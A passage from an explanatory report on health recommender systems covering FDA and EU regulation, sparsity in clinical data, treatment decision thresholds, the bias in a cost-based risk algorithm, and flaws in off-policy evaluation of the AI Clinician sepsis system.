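The fourth condition gives developers a reason to build recommenders that people can understand. A model like Polygrid, which shows its calculation, has a better chance of meeting it than a neural network that gives a doctor only a list of drugs. The law doesn't ban the network, but its developer would probably have to treat it as a device. Congress's lighter regulation of readable models makes sense only if professionals can actually review the basis of the advice, which experiments would need to test.

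The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance isn't legally binding, but companies use it to predict what the agency will do.

The main change in the 6 January revision is that the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives just one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A developer might be confident that only one antibiotic suits a particular infection when a specialist would consider two suitable.

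Some critics thought the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software was too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their argument that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The revised guidance relaxes the rule on single recommendations but keeps the overall approach.

The guidance gives examples of software that can be exempt. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists drug interaction alerts, sets of orders based on guidelines and ranked lists of treatments among the functions that typically meet the third condition. Software that predicts a patient's future heart risk from established data such as weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can also be exempt. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, it would become a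 regulated device if it used unvalidated inputs or predicted an imminent event.

The exemption depends mostly on who receives the advice and whether that person can check it. None of its four conditions concerns how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, so software that ranks cancer drugs for a doctor faces the same test as software that ranks skin creams for one. Harm does affect other decisions, though. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the same statute lets it bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

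### European law grades the harm more directly

The European Union uses several laws that overlap. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose and grades it by what could go wrong. Under Rule 11 of that regulation, software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to one of these classes:

| What the decisions could cause | Class |
|---|---|
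| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

Other medical software is usually in class I, unless it monitors processes in the body. Manufacturers can mostly assess class I products themselves, but an independent organisation has to assess products in class IIa and above before they go on sale.

This grading also determines which medical software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment. The Act also lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants and prioritising patients for emergency care.

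Developers of high-risk systems will have several duties under the AI Act. They must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically
- give users enough information to interpret the output
- design the system so that people can oversee it and override it
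- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The human oversight duty specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A hospital can't fulfil the purpose of this duty just by putting a doctor's name on each decision.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review names medical devices among those products. A drug recommender must therefore already comply with device law, but it has until August 2028 to comply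 with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The details may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the list that connects them to the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

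A shop's recommender is more likely to come under the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms that carry other people's content or goods. Article 27 requires a platform to state the main parameters of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing them. Small companies are generally exempt.

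This is a much weaker duty than giving a faithful explanation. A marketplace might disclose that it ranks products mainly by past purchases, price and delivery time, and explain why purchases count most. Customers would then know roughly how the system works, but not why it suggested a particular product to them.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. This part of the law takes account of how many people a recommender reaches, which the device classes don't.

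### A running shoe, a diet tip and a drug change

Three simple recommendations show how these laws work in practice. The diet tip appears twice because the rules depend heavily on who receives it.

| Recommendation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An online marketplace suggests a running shoe | No device rules, but sellers have ordinary duties of care | The marketplace must disclose its recommender's main parameters |
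| An app tells a healthy person to eat more fibre | Exempt as lifestyle software | Not a medical device |
| An app tells someone with kidney disease to eat less potassium | May be a device; can't use the exemption for advice to professionals | Probably a medical device, with a class based on the possible harm |
| Software suggests that a doctor change a patient's drug | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | A medical device, at least class IIa; AI Act duties from August 2028 if it uses AI |

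Recommending running shoes is the easiest case, because a bad suggestion might cause blisters and the runner can return the shoes. In the EU, the disclosure duty applies to marketplaces with other sellers, so it usually wouldn't cover a shop that sells only its own stock. That could change if the company said its software chose shoes to treat a foot disease, because the software would then have a medical purpose.

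The fibre tip falls under a separate US exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. The FDA also has a lenient policy on low-risk wellness products. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the agency also revised this policy on 6 January 2026. EU device law also excludes lifestyle and well-being software.

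Potassium is different because too much or too little can be dangerous, especially for people with kidney disease. The app is now helping to manage a disease, and the patient may not be able to tell whether the advice is right. If the software gave the same tip to a doctor instead, it could qualify for the American exemption.

The US and EU differ most on the drug change. If the software recommends replacing one blood pressure drug with another and shows the doctor the patient's test results and the guideline behind the suggestion, it could be sold in the United States without FDA review. In the EU, it would need an independent assessment and could well belong to class IIb or III, since the wrong drug can cause serious injury. A simple program that only applies rules written by people may fall outside the AI Act, but device law would still cover it.

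So American law can treat a drug recommendation to a doctor more leniently than a diet tip to a patient. This is defensible if the doctor can spot mistakes that the patient would miss. EU law puts more weight on the harm a mistake would cause if nobody spotted it.

These laws don't follow risk alone, because they also depend on what the software is for. The dangerous combinations in the Amazon lawsuits would be in the same row as the running shoe. A general shopping recommender has no medical purpose, so the device rules in both places don't cover it, however dangerous a particular suggestion may be. In the United States, the courts had to deal with the alleged harm after people had died. The EU requires very large platforms to assess risks, which comes closer to prevention but leaves much of the choice of safeguards to the platform.

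### Small harms spread over many people

One objection is that grading recommendations by the worst harm to one person can miss a small harm to many people. In a hypothetical example, a recipe app has 10 million users, and its suggestions raise their chance of developing diabetes within ten years from 1.0% to 1.1%, which adds 10,000 cases. A hospital drug recommender that seriously injures 1 in 1,000 of its 20,000 patients harms 20 people. Device rules would focus on the hospital system and might ignore the app.

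The surveys give some reason to take this seriously. De Croon and colleagues cite an estimate that choices such as poor diet and inactivity can contribute to as much as three quarters of US healthcare costs. Su and colleagues warn that a minor health decision can have hard-to-predict "butterfly effects". The same review found that researchers prefer to work on diet because its risks seem low, so the advice that reaches the most people may get the least scrutiny.

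Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal such harms. In the 73 systems that De Croon and colleagues reviewed, only 39 evaluations involved users, with an average of 59 participants, excluding one study with 8,057. Studies that gave a duration lasted 68 days on average. To detect an increase from 1.0% to 1.1% reliably, a trial would need about 163,000 people in each of two groups and would have to last ten years. The group size assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

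One answer is to include reach in the calculation:

expected harm = number of people × chance of harm per person × severity

The formula would rank the recipe app as riskier than the drug recommender unless one drug injury counted as at least 500 times as bad as one case of diabetes. It is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it's a weak basis for legal duties. Nobody knows the chance of harm for most diet apps, and people disagree about how many mild harms are as bad as one death. A dangerous product could also escape strict requirements because few people use it.

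It seems better to keep strict rules for recommendations that could badly injure one person and add a different kind of duty for systems with many users. The EU's rules for very large platforms impose a duty somewhat like this, but a recipe app with 10 million users would fall far below their threshold.

Companies could also check the recommendations themselves without waiting years for people to become ill. Su and colleagues describe a study in which Trattner and Elsweiler scored the healthiness of online recipes using guidelines from the World Health Organization and the UK's Food Standards Agency. A recipe app could compare the average score of the meals it suggests with that of the meals people choose on their own. If an update made the suggestions less healthy, the company could find out within days.

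## Whether clinical data are dense or sparse

People who build clinical recommenders disagree about whether their data are dense. De Lima and colleagues describe parts of healthcare as "dense-data" domains. *StratMed* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a drug recommender designed to cope with sparse data. *A novel approach for e-health recommender systems* (Alsaaidah, Shambour and colleagues) lists sparsity among the field's significant limitations.

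These descriptions of clinical data as dense or sparse can all be right because they refer to different data. De Lima and colleagues describe a table of patients' assessment scores. The StratMed team describes links between drugs and diseases, most of which are weak or rare. Alsaaidah and colleagues work with people's ratings of healthcare items and services, which form the same kind of user-item matrix that e-commerce recommenders use.

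A recommender that plans care needs a table describing the patients and another recording what professionals recommended. To learn what works, it also needs a table of how patients did afterwards. These three tables have very different densities.

### Densities side by side

MovieLens 1M is a public set of film ratings that researchers often use to test recommenders. *Spectral Collaborative Filtering* (2018) lists 1,000,209 ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people, so the density is 4.2% (1,000,209 ÷ (6,040 × 3,900)). *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a density of about 4.5%, which is the result for 3,706 films.

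Even 4% is unusually dense for ratings data. *Where are we in embedding spaces?* (2021) uses two MovieLens datasets and four others, including two from Amazon, and those four are all less than 0.4% dense. In Amazon's raw instant video ratings, the average customer rated 1.4 of 23,965 titles. Across all of Amazon's products, about two in ten million possible customer-product pairs have a rating, according to *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (2026).

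The table below compares two of these sets with the clinical tables from earlier sections. For referrals and advice, a filled cell means the professional made the recommendation.

| Table | Rows × columns | Filled cells | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon instant video ratings | 426,922 × 23,965 | 583,933 | 0.006% |
| MovieLens 1M film ratings | 6,040 × 3,900 | 1,000,209 | 4.2% |
| Referrals in São Paulo | 128 × 11 | about 138 | 10% |
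| Referrals and advice in France | 958 × 22 | about 4,350 | 21% |
| WHOQOL-BREF quality-of-life scores | 100 × 4 | 400 | 100% |

De Lima and colleagues report an average of 1.08 referrals per patient out of 11 in São Paulo and 4.54 out of 22 in France, which gives densities of about 10% and 21%. The description of each patient is complete, but the record of what professionals recommended is mostly zeros, though it is still much denser than the equivalent table for an online shop.

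A table of scores can be complete even if the questionnaires behind it have gaps. The scoring rules for WHOQOL-BREF, for example, still give a score for every domain when a person skips one question in each.

A dense table can still contain little data. The WHOQOL-BREF table has 400 numbers, while the average MovieLens user alone supplied 166 ratings. The four WHOQOL-BREF scores are also correlated, so their information partly overlaps.

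### Rare referrals

A zero in a referral table tells us more than an empty cell in a shop's sales data, because a shopper may never have seen the product, while a nurse who has just assessed a patient can consider every referral on a short list. The zero is closer to a decision not to refer, though that decision is not always reliable. De Lima and colleagues cite research showing that professionals differ considerably in how often they refer patients, for largely unexplained reasons. Some zeros may therefore depend more on the nurse than on the patient.

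The referrals are also very unevenly distributed. Of the 128 patients in São Paulo with real referrals, 86 have the same one. Seven of the 11 kinds of referral occur fewer than five times, and four occur only once. If a referral occurs only once, that patient can be in the training data or the test data but not both, so the software has either no example to learn from or no example to be tested on.

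Common measures of accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a program gives everyone only the most common referral. It misses 138 − 86 = 52 referrals and makes 128 − 86 = 42 wrong ones, so 94 of the 1,408 cells are wrong. The program is right in 93% of cells even though it never makes ten of the 11 kinds of referral.

The F1 score is better at exposing such a program. It combines precision, the share of the program's recommendations that match the professionals', with recall, the share of the professionals' referrals that the program finds:

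F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the most common referral, precision is 86/128 = 0.67 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80. For the other ten kinds, F1 is 0, so the average over all 11 is 0.07. Tossing a coin for every cell would average about 0.12, because it would find some of the rare referrals by luck. This is how random guessing could beat trained models on one metric in de Lima and colleagues' tests.

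The French records have the same problem in a milder form. Tavassoli and colleagues report that 642 of the 958 people received nutritional advice and 22 received a referral to a psychiatrist. If a developer kept a fifth of the records for testing, the model would have about 18 psychiatric referrals to learn from and four to be tested on. Missing one of those four would lower the measured recall by 25 percentage points.

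### When a missing test is informative

Hospital records differ from standardised assessments because doctors order any given test only for some patients. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 common laboratory tests. They selected one result for each test a patient had in a year. The resulting 8,867,400 observations would fill at most 4.9% of a table with a row for each patient and a column for each test. That is about as sparse as MovieLens, even though they excluded tests that fewer than 1,000 patients had.

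The gaps in clinical data don't occur at random. Doctors ordered a white blood cell count for 34% of the patients, and 92.9% of those patients were alive three years later, compared with 95.0% of all patients. These figures imply a survival rate of about 96.1% among untested patients. Survival was lower among tested patients because doctors order the test more often for people who seem ill. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and race.

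Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

The time of a test can predict survival better than its result. Among patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely test people in the middle of the night unless they are worried about them. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where the result or the timing improved the prediction.

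If an engineer building a clinical recommender fills each missing white cell count with the average of the measured ones, the software will treat untested patients as though they were as ill as tested ones. Adding a column that shows whether a doctor ordered the test preserves the distinction between the two groups.

But the new column partly records doctors' habits, which vary between hospitals and change over time. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. A recommender could also weaken the signal it relies on. If it starts suggesting white cell counts for more patients, an order will no longer show that a doctor was worried.

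### Making a table denser by dropping people

Engineers can increase density by removing people with few entries. *Spectral Collaborative Filtering* converted the Amazon video ratings to yes-or-no data and dropped customers with fewer than five interactions, and the density rose from 0.006% to 0.12%. The shop then knows less about occasional customers, which is a modest loss.

In a hospital, the same step changes which patients the software learns from. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic care. They used a standard scale of overall health on which class 1 means healthy and class 4 means severe, life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

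Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and a dataset includes only patients with plenty of data. If that keeps 80 of the severely ill and 90 of the other 900, the severely ill make up 47% of the dataset instead of 10%. A recommender trained on it may suggest too much treatment for a typical patient.

A sparse record doesn't always mean the patient is healthy. People may receive care at several institutions, so one hospital's record can lack critical events (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017, *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*).

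Complete assessments don't prevent this kind of selection, because a dataset with no missing values can still leave out most healthy people. In the French programme, the initial screening found a possible problem in 94% of people, compared with 69% in a smaller Chinese study of younger people. Tavassoli and colleagues suggest that some professionals may have preferred to screen people who already seemed frail, and that many participants came from hospital geriatric services.

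### Why rare diseases stay sparse in large databases

Adding patients to a database adds rows, but it doesn't make the column for a rare disease any denser. If a disease affects 1 in 20,000 patients, a database of 86,000 will contain about four cases. A database ten times as large will contain about 43, which helps, but the column will still be 0.005% full. The larger database will probably also include diseases that the smaller one didn't, each with a few cases.

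Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Leave No Patient Behind*, found that a few diagnoses were very common in the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV hospital records, while many others were rare. The researchers divided the MIMIC-IV patients into five equal groups by how common each patient's rarest diagnosis was. Existing drug recommenders were clearly less accurate for the group with the rarest diagnoses than for the group with the most common ones.

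Lack of data may not explain the whole gap, because patients with rarer diagnoses also had more diagnoses and procedures and took more drugs, including less common ones. Their prescriptions would be harder to predict even with many examples. Either way, the software is least accurate for patients with complicated needs.

According to Li and colleagues, who developed StratMed, the imbalance causes a model to leave out necessary drugs for rare diseases because it has learned too little about them, and to add too many drugs for common conditions because they dominate its training.

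Both teams tried to get more from the rare cases. StratMed sorts the links in the data by strength and boosts the medium and weak ones. Its accuracy on MIMIC-III was only 0.36% higher than the next best model's, but an average over all patients could hide a larger gain for the few with rare diseases.

Zhao and colleagues first train their model on two tasks that don't involve prescriptions. One is to predict whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. The other is to reconstruct a patient's full list of codes from a summary. This training exposes the model to rare codes before it learns to recommend drugs, and the researchers report accurate recommendations for patients with both rare and common diseases.

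### The table that is always sparse

To know which treatment is best for a patient, a recommender would need a table with a column for each treatment, showing how the patient would do on it. At any one decision, the patient gets one treatment and nobody sees the results of the others:

highest possible density = 1 ÷ number of options

The psoriasis system has 22 treatments, so its 852 consultations fill at most 4.5% (1/22) of such a table. A table of whole care plans would be far sparser, since each patient gets one of about 4.2 million possible plans.

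Adding more patients doesn't make clinical data denser. Someone who has rated one film can watch another the next day, and the first will hardly affect the second rating. A patient can sometimes switch drugs, but by then the disease may have changed, possibly because of the first drug.

Even the one filled cell can be uncertain, because patients don't always follow advice. In the French programme, 274 people had a second in-depth assessment. Of these, 26 had fully followed the earlier recommendations, 176 had followed them partly and 39 hadn't followed them. The information is missing for the other 33. So there is adherence data for only 241 of the 958 people who were assessed in depth.

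### What complete scores can and can't do

Complete scores make it much easier to compare patients. In the invented shop with 100,000 products, two customers who each bought 50 at random would share 0.025 products on average. Real customers overlap more because they favour popular products, but many pairs still share very few. When any two people complete the same assessment, a recommender can compare them on every score, so a new patient poses no cold start problem. Having only four or five scores per person also makes a readable model like Polygrid feasible.

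Complete scores can also help researchers estimate a treatment's effect, because they show how patients differed beforehand. In this invented example, nurses refer some people to a physiotherapist and six months later score everyone's mobility from 0 to 12.

| Starting score | Referred: people, later average | Not referred: people, later average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 people, 6 | 20 people, 5 |
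| 10 | 20 people, 11 | 80 people, 10 |
| Everyone | 100 people, 7 | 100 people, 9 |

Overall, people whom nurses referred to physiotherapy end up two points lower than those they didn't refer, so physiotherapy looks harmful. But among people with the same starting score, those referred end up one point higher. The overall figures are misleading because nurses mostly referred people who already had poor mobility. Seeing this requires a starting score for everyone.

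Physiotherapy may still not have caused the one-point difference. Perhaps the 20 people with poor mobility and no referral were too ill to attend, and would have done worse anyway. If the table doesn't record how ill people were, complete scores can't correct for it. *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data* warns that health records may omit factors that influenced the choice of treatment. And if nurses refer everyone who scores 4, there are no untreated people with that score to compare them with.

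The referral table alone can't show whether the referrals helped, and good intentions and careful planning aren't enough reason to assume they did. Tavassoli and colleagues mention that the first results of an earlier French programme to prevent loss of independence in older people showed no significant effect on outcomes such as time in hospital or readmissions.

### Small samples and restricted access

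Anyone can download MovieLens, and researchers have built many recommenders for data like it. Clinical records are harder to get. The French programme stores its data on an approved server in France under data protection law, and professionals can see only their own patients' records. Agniel and colleagues share their data with researchers who register and submit a data use agreement.

De Lima and colleagues didn't have the French records, so they had to calculate the average of 4.54 recommendations from a published table of totals. The totals show how common each recommendation was but not which patients received it, so a model can't learn from them to match advice to scores.

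The datasets the team obtained are small. If a model gets 67% of 128 care plans exactly right, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. A clinic would need records for about 6,400 patients to collect 50 examples of a referral that occurs once in 128 patients.

Long computing times, as well as limited access to data, can keep samples small. The national survey of ageing provided 7,175 usable assessments, but the team used a tenth of them because Polygrid takes so long to compute.

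Pooling records from several places would help with rare referrals, but only if the places use the same assessment. The three Brazilian collections have complete scores for 100, 510 and 718 people, from instruments with four, five and five domains. Two of the instruments measure capacities and the other measures deficits, so their scores shouldn't share columns. Combining all three would give a table with 1,328 rows and 14 columns, with only 35% of the cells filled.

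## What a wrong recommendation costs and how safety can be tested

A clinical recommender will make some wrong suggestions no matter how many records it learns from. How sure it should be before making a suggestion depends on the harm if the suggestion is wrong and the benefit if it is right. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed this as a formula, which gives "high stakes" a fairly exact meaning.

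*How do physicians decide to treat* illustrates the problem with a sore throat. An antibiotic helps if the patient has a streptococcal infection and otherwise brings only side effects, but the doctor can't be certain which is the case. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a value, U:

| | Infection | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U₁ | U₂ |
| Doctor doesn't treat | U₃ | U₄ |

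Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. If p is the probability of infection, the average value of each choice is:

- treating: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂
- not treating: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

The benefit B is what treatment gains for someone with the infection, U₁ − U₃. The harm H is what it costs someone without it, U₄ − U₂. Treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

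p > H ÷ (H + B)

The same rule works for any recommendation if p is the probability that it helps. The numbers here are invented:

| Recommendation | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Worth making if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product on a shop's page | 1 cent | 2 dollars | 0.5% |
| A fairly safe, effective treatment | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A risky treatment with a modest benefit | 4 | 1 | 80% |

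A shop can sensibly show a product that only one customer in 200 wants. If a doctor used the same threshold to recommend a risky treatment, nearly everyone who took it would face its risks without benefiting.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A treatment with a harm of 1,000 and a benefit of 4,000 also has a threshold of 20%, but mistakes about p cause much larger losses. If the software estimates p at 30% when it is really 10%, it recommends the treatment, and the average loss per patient is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = 500, compared with 0.5 for the treatment in the table. High stakes are therefore a reason to put more effort into estimating the probability accurately, even when the threshold is low.

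SafeDrug and EviDrug each apply a single threshold to every class of drug, which makes sense under this formula only if every drug has the same ratio of harm to benefit. They also estimate the probability that a doctor would prescribe the drug, whereas the formula requires the probability that the drug would help.

### What the formula leaves out

In the shop, the company that wastes the slot is also the one that would have earned the two dollars. In a clinic the patient bears most of the harm, and patients disagree about how bad a given harm is. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a number for this. Their main example is a patient who has already had a blood clot and could take an anticoagulant to prevent another. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a new clot without it is above:

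how bad a bleed is compared with a clot × risk of a bleed ÷ share of clots prevented

Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. Someone who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold is 7.5%. If a recommender has one built-in threshold, its developer has decided for both of them how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

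The formula also treats the decision as final. A patient can stop taking a blood pressure drug that causes dizziness, and the doctor learns something from trying it, but nobody can undo an operation. Doctors can also often gather more information before choosing a treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the formula to include testing, with a lower threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. When the probability lies between them, the best recommendation is a test.

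The formula already includes the harm of not treating, because B is also what a sick patient loses without treatment. But people may not give that harm the weight the evidence supports. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with 242 young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have tuberculosis despite a negative test. The physicians typically considered failing to treat a sick patient three times as bad as treating someone without the disease, which gives a threshold of 25%. Published data implied a ratio of 16, or a threshold of about 6%. The physicians also put the risk of dying from the treatment at 0.7%, nearly eight times the published figure.

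If a patient has a 15% chance of tuberculosis, these physicians would intuitively wait, even though the data support treatment. A recommender trained on their decisions would learn to recommend waiting. A penalty for drug interactions, like SafeDrug's, similarly biases a recommender towards leaving drugs out.

### Why a shop can experiment freely

To use the formula, a developer has to know how often a recommendation helps. A shop can find out with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns half of its visitors to the old recommender and the rest to the new one, then compares sales.

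Suppose 2.0% of an online shop's visitors buy something with the old recommender, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 2.1% with a new one. It needs about 315,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A shop with 200,000 visitors a day could finish the test in a little over three days. It can also show random products to a few visitors to learn about items that nobody has clicked on yet. If the experiment goes badly, some customers see poor suggestions for a few days.

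Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a sequence of decisions from rewards, normally relies on this kind of trial and error. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call this approach "patently unethical" for real patients. A hospital can still run a randomised trial, but it needs an ethics committee's approval, some reason to think the new treatment may be at least as good as the old one, and usually the patients' consent.

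Results also take longer to appear in healthcare. A shop sees a purchase within minutes of the suggestion, whereas a patient in intensive care may go through 20 rounds of treatment decisions before anyone knows whether they will survive, which makes it hard to tell which decision mattered. Measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, can mislead. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could end in worse survival.

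Perhaps for these reasons, few developers measure health. *Health Recommender Systems Development, Usage, and Evaluation from 2010 to 2022* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 63 studies of systems for patients and the public. Twenty-nine measured predictive performance, such as precision and recall, 20 used measures such as satisfaction, and only ten measured health outcomes or changes in behaviour. *Evaluation of health recommender systems* (Ananthakrishnan, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of existing evaluations as mixed. Some found better outcomes, while others found no difference between users and people on a waiting list.

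### When cost stood in for need

When developers lack data on patient outcomes, they usually test whether the software agrees with past decisions. *Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* (Schlör, 2022) describes a planned recommender for a hospital that offers about 2,000 kinds of examination. The hospital has good records of the examinations it performed and billed, but Schlör points out that these records don't necessarily show what was best for the patient.

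The best-known example of this problem involves software that picks patients rather than treatments. Many US health systems use such software to find people with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Treating equally sick people equally would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

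Among patients with very high risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The software predicted healthcare costs, and its users treated high predicted costs as a sign of need. But care costs less for people who have trouble getting it than for equally sick people who get it easily. In a hypothetical example, two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted both figures perfectly would still rank the second patient lower.

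A better algorithm or more data would therefore not have helped, and neither would the usual tests. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured target. The researchers discovered the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, which the model wasn't trained to predict.

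A shop that predicts spending runs less risk of this mistake, because spending is close to what it wants.

### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

Some developers train recommenders on patients' survival instead of doctors' decisions. The most debated example is the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses.

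*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers trained the system on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, the intensive care records that SafeDrug also uses. It works in these steps:

1. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar measurements.
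2. It sorts treatments into 25 actions, from five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors.
3. It estimates from the records how likely patients are to move from one state to another after each action.
4. It finds the action in each state that leads to the highest expected reward, where surviving for 90 days earns 100 points and dying costs 100.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher average value than the doctors'. In a separate group of hospital patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended.

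No patient had received treatment from the software, so both results relied on records of what doctors did. Estimating how one treatment policy would perform from the records of another is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used a common form of it, importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight:

weight = product, over all decisions, of (chance that the software makes the doctor's choice ÷ chance that doctors make it)

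Suppose a patient's care involved three decisions, and doctors make the same choices for similar patients 50%, 40% and 50% of the time. If the software would always have made those choices, the patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.4 × 1/0.5 = 10, so this patient counts as ten patients. If the software would never have made one of those choices, the weight is zero and the patient drops out of the calculation. The software's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

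Almost all patients with long stays are excluded from the comparison, because the doctor and the software must agree on every decision. If they agree on 80% of decisions, they agree on all 13 decisions in a stay for only about 5% of patients (0.8¹³). At 60% agreement, the share falls to about 0.1%.

### Why doing nothing scored so well

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, tested this method on a sepsis policy they had learned from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging about 15 hours instead of 52. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted.

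Under one version of the estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those who hadn't needed either treatment, and most of them survived.

The team also examined the argument that the software must be right because patients do best when their doctors agree with it. They plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the graph looked much the same when they replaced the recommendations with random ones or with no treatment. Very sick patients get large doses and often die, while most recommended doses are small, so the patients with large gaps are mainly the very sick. This seriously weakens the AI Clinician's result about matching doses, although the team tested a different policy from the AI Clinician's.

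In another experiment, the team defined patient states by sorting patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering program. They learned a policy from these states, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, so the recommended dose could change because of the random starting point.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician because in most of its developers' 500 test runs, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that when patients die despite good care, the deaths lower the doctors' score but not the score of software that would have acted differently, because those patients drop out of the software's evaluation. They also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient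 during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues attributed the no-drug result, much as Gottesman's team had, to a score based only on the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and a narrower group of patients, and that a single patient proves little. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

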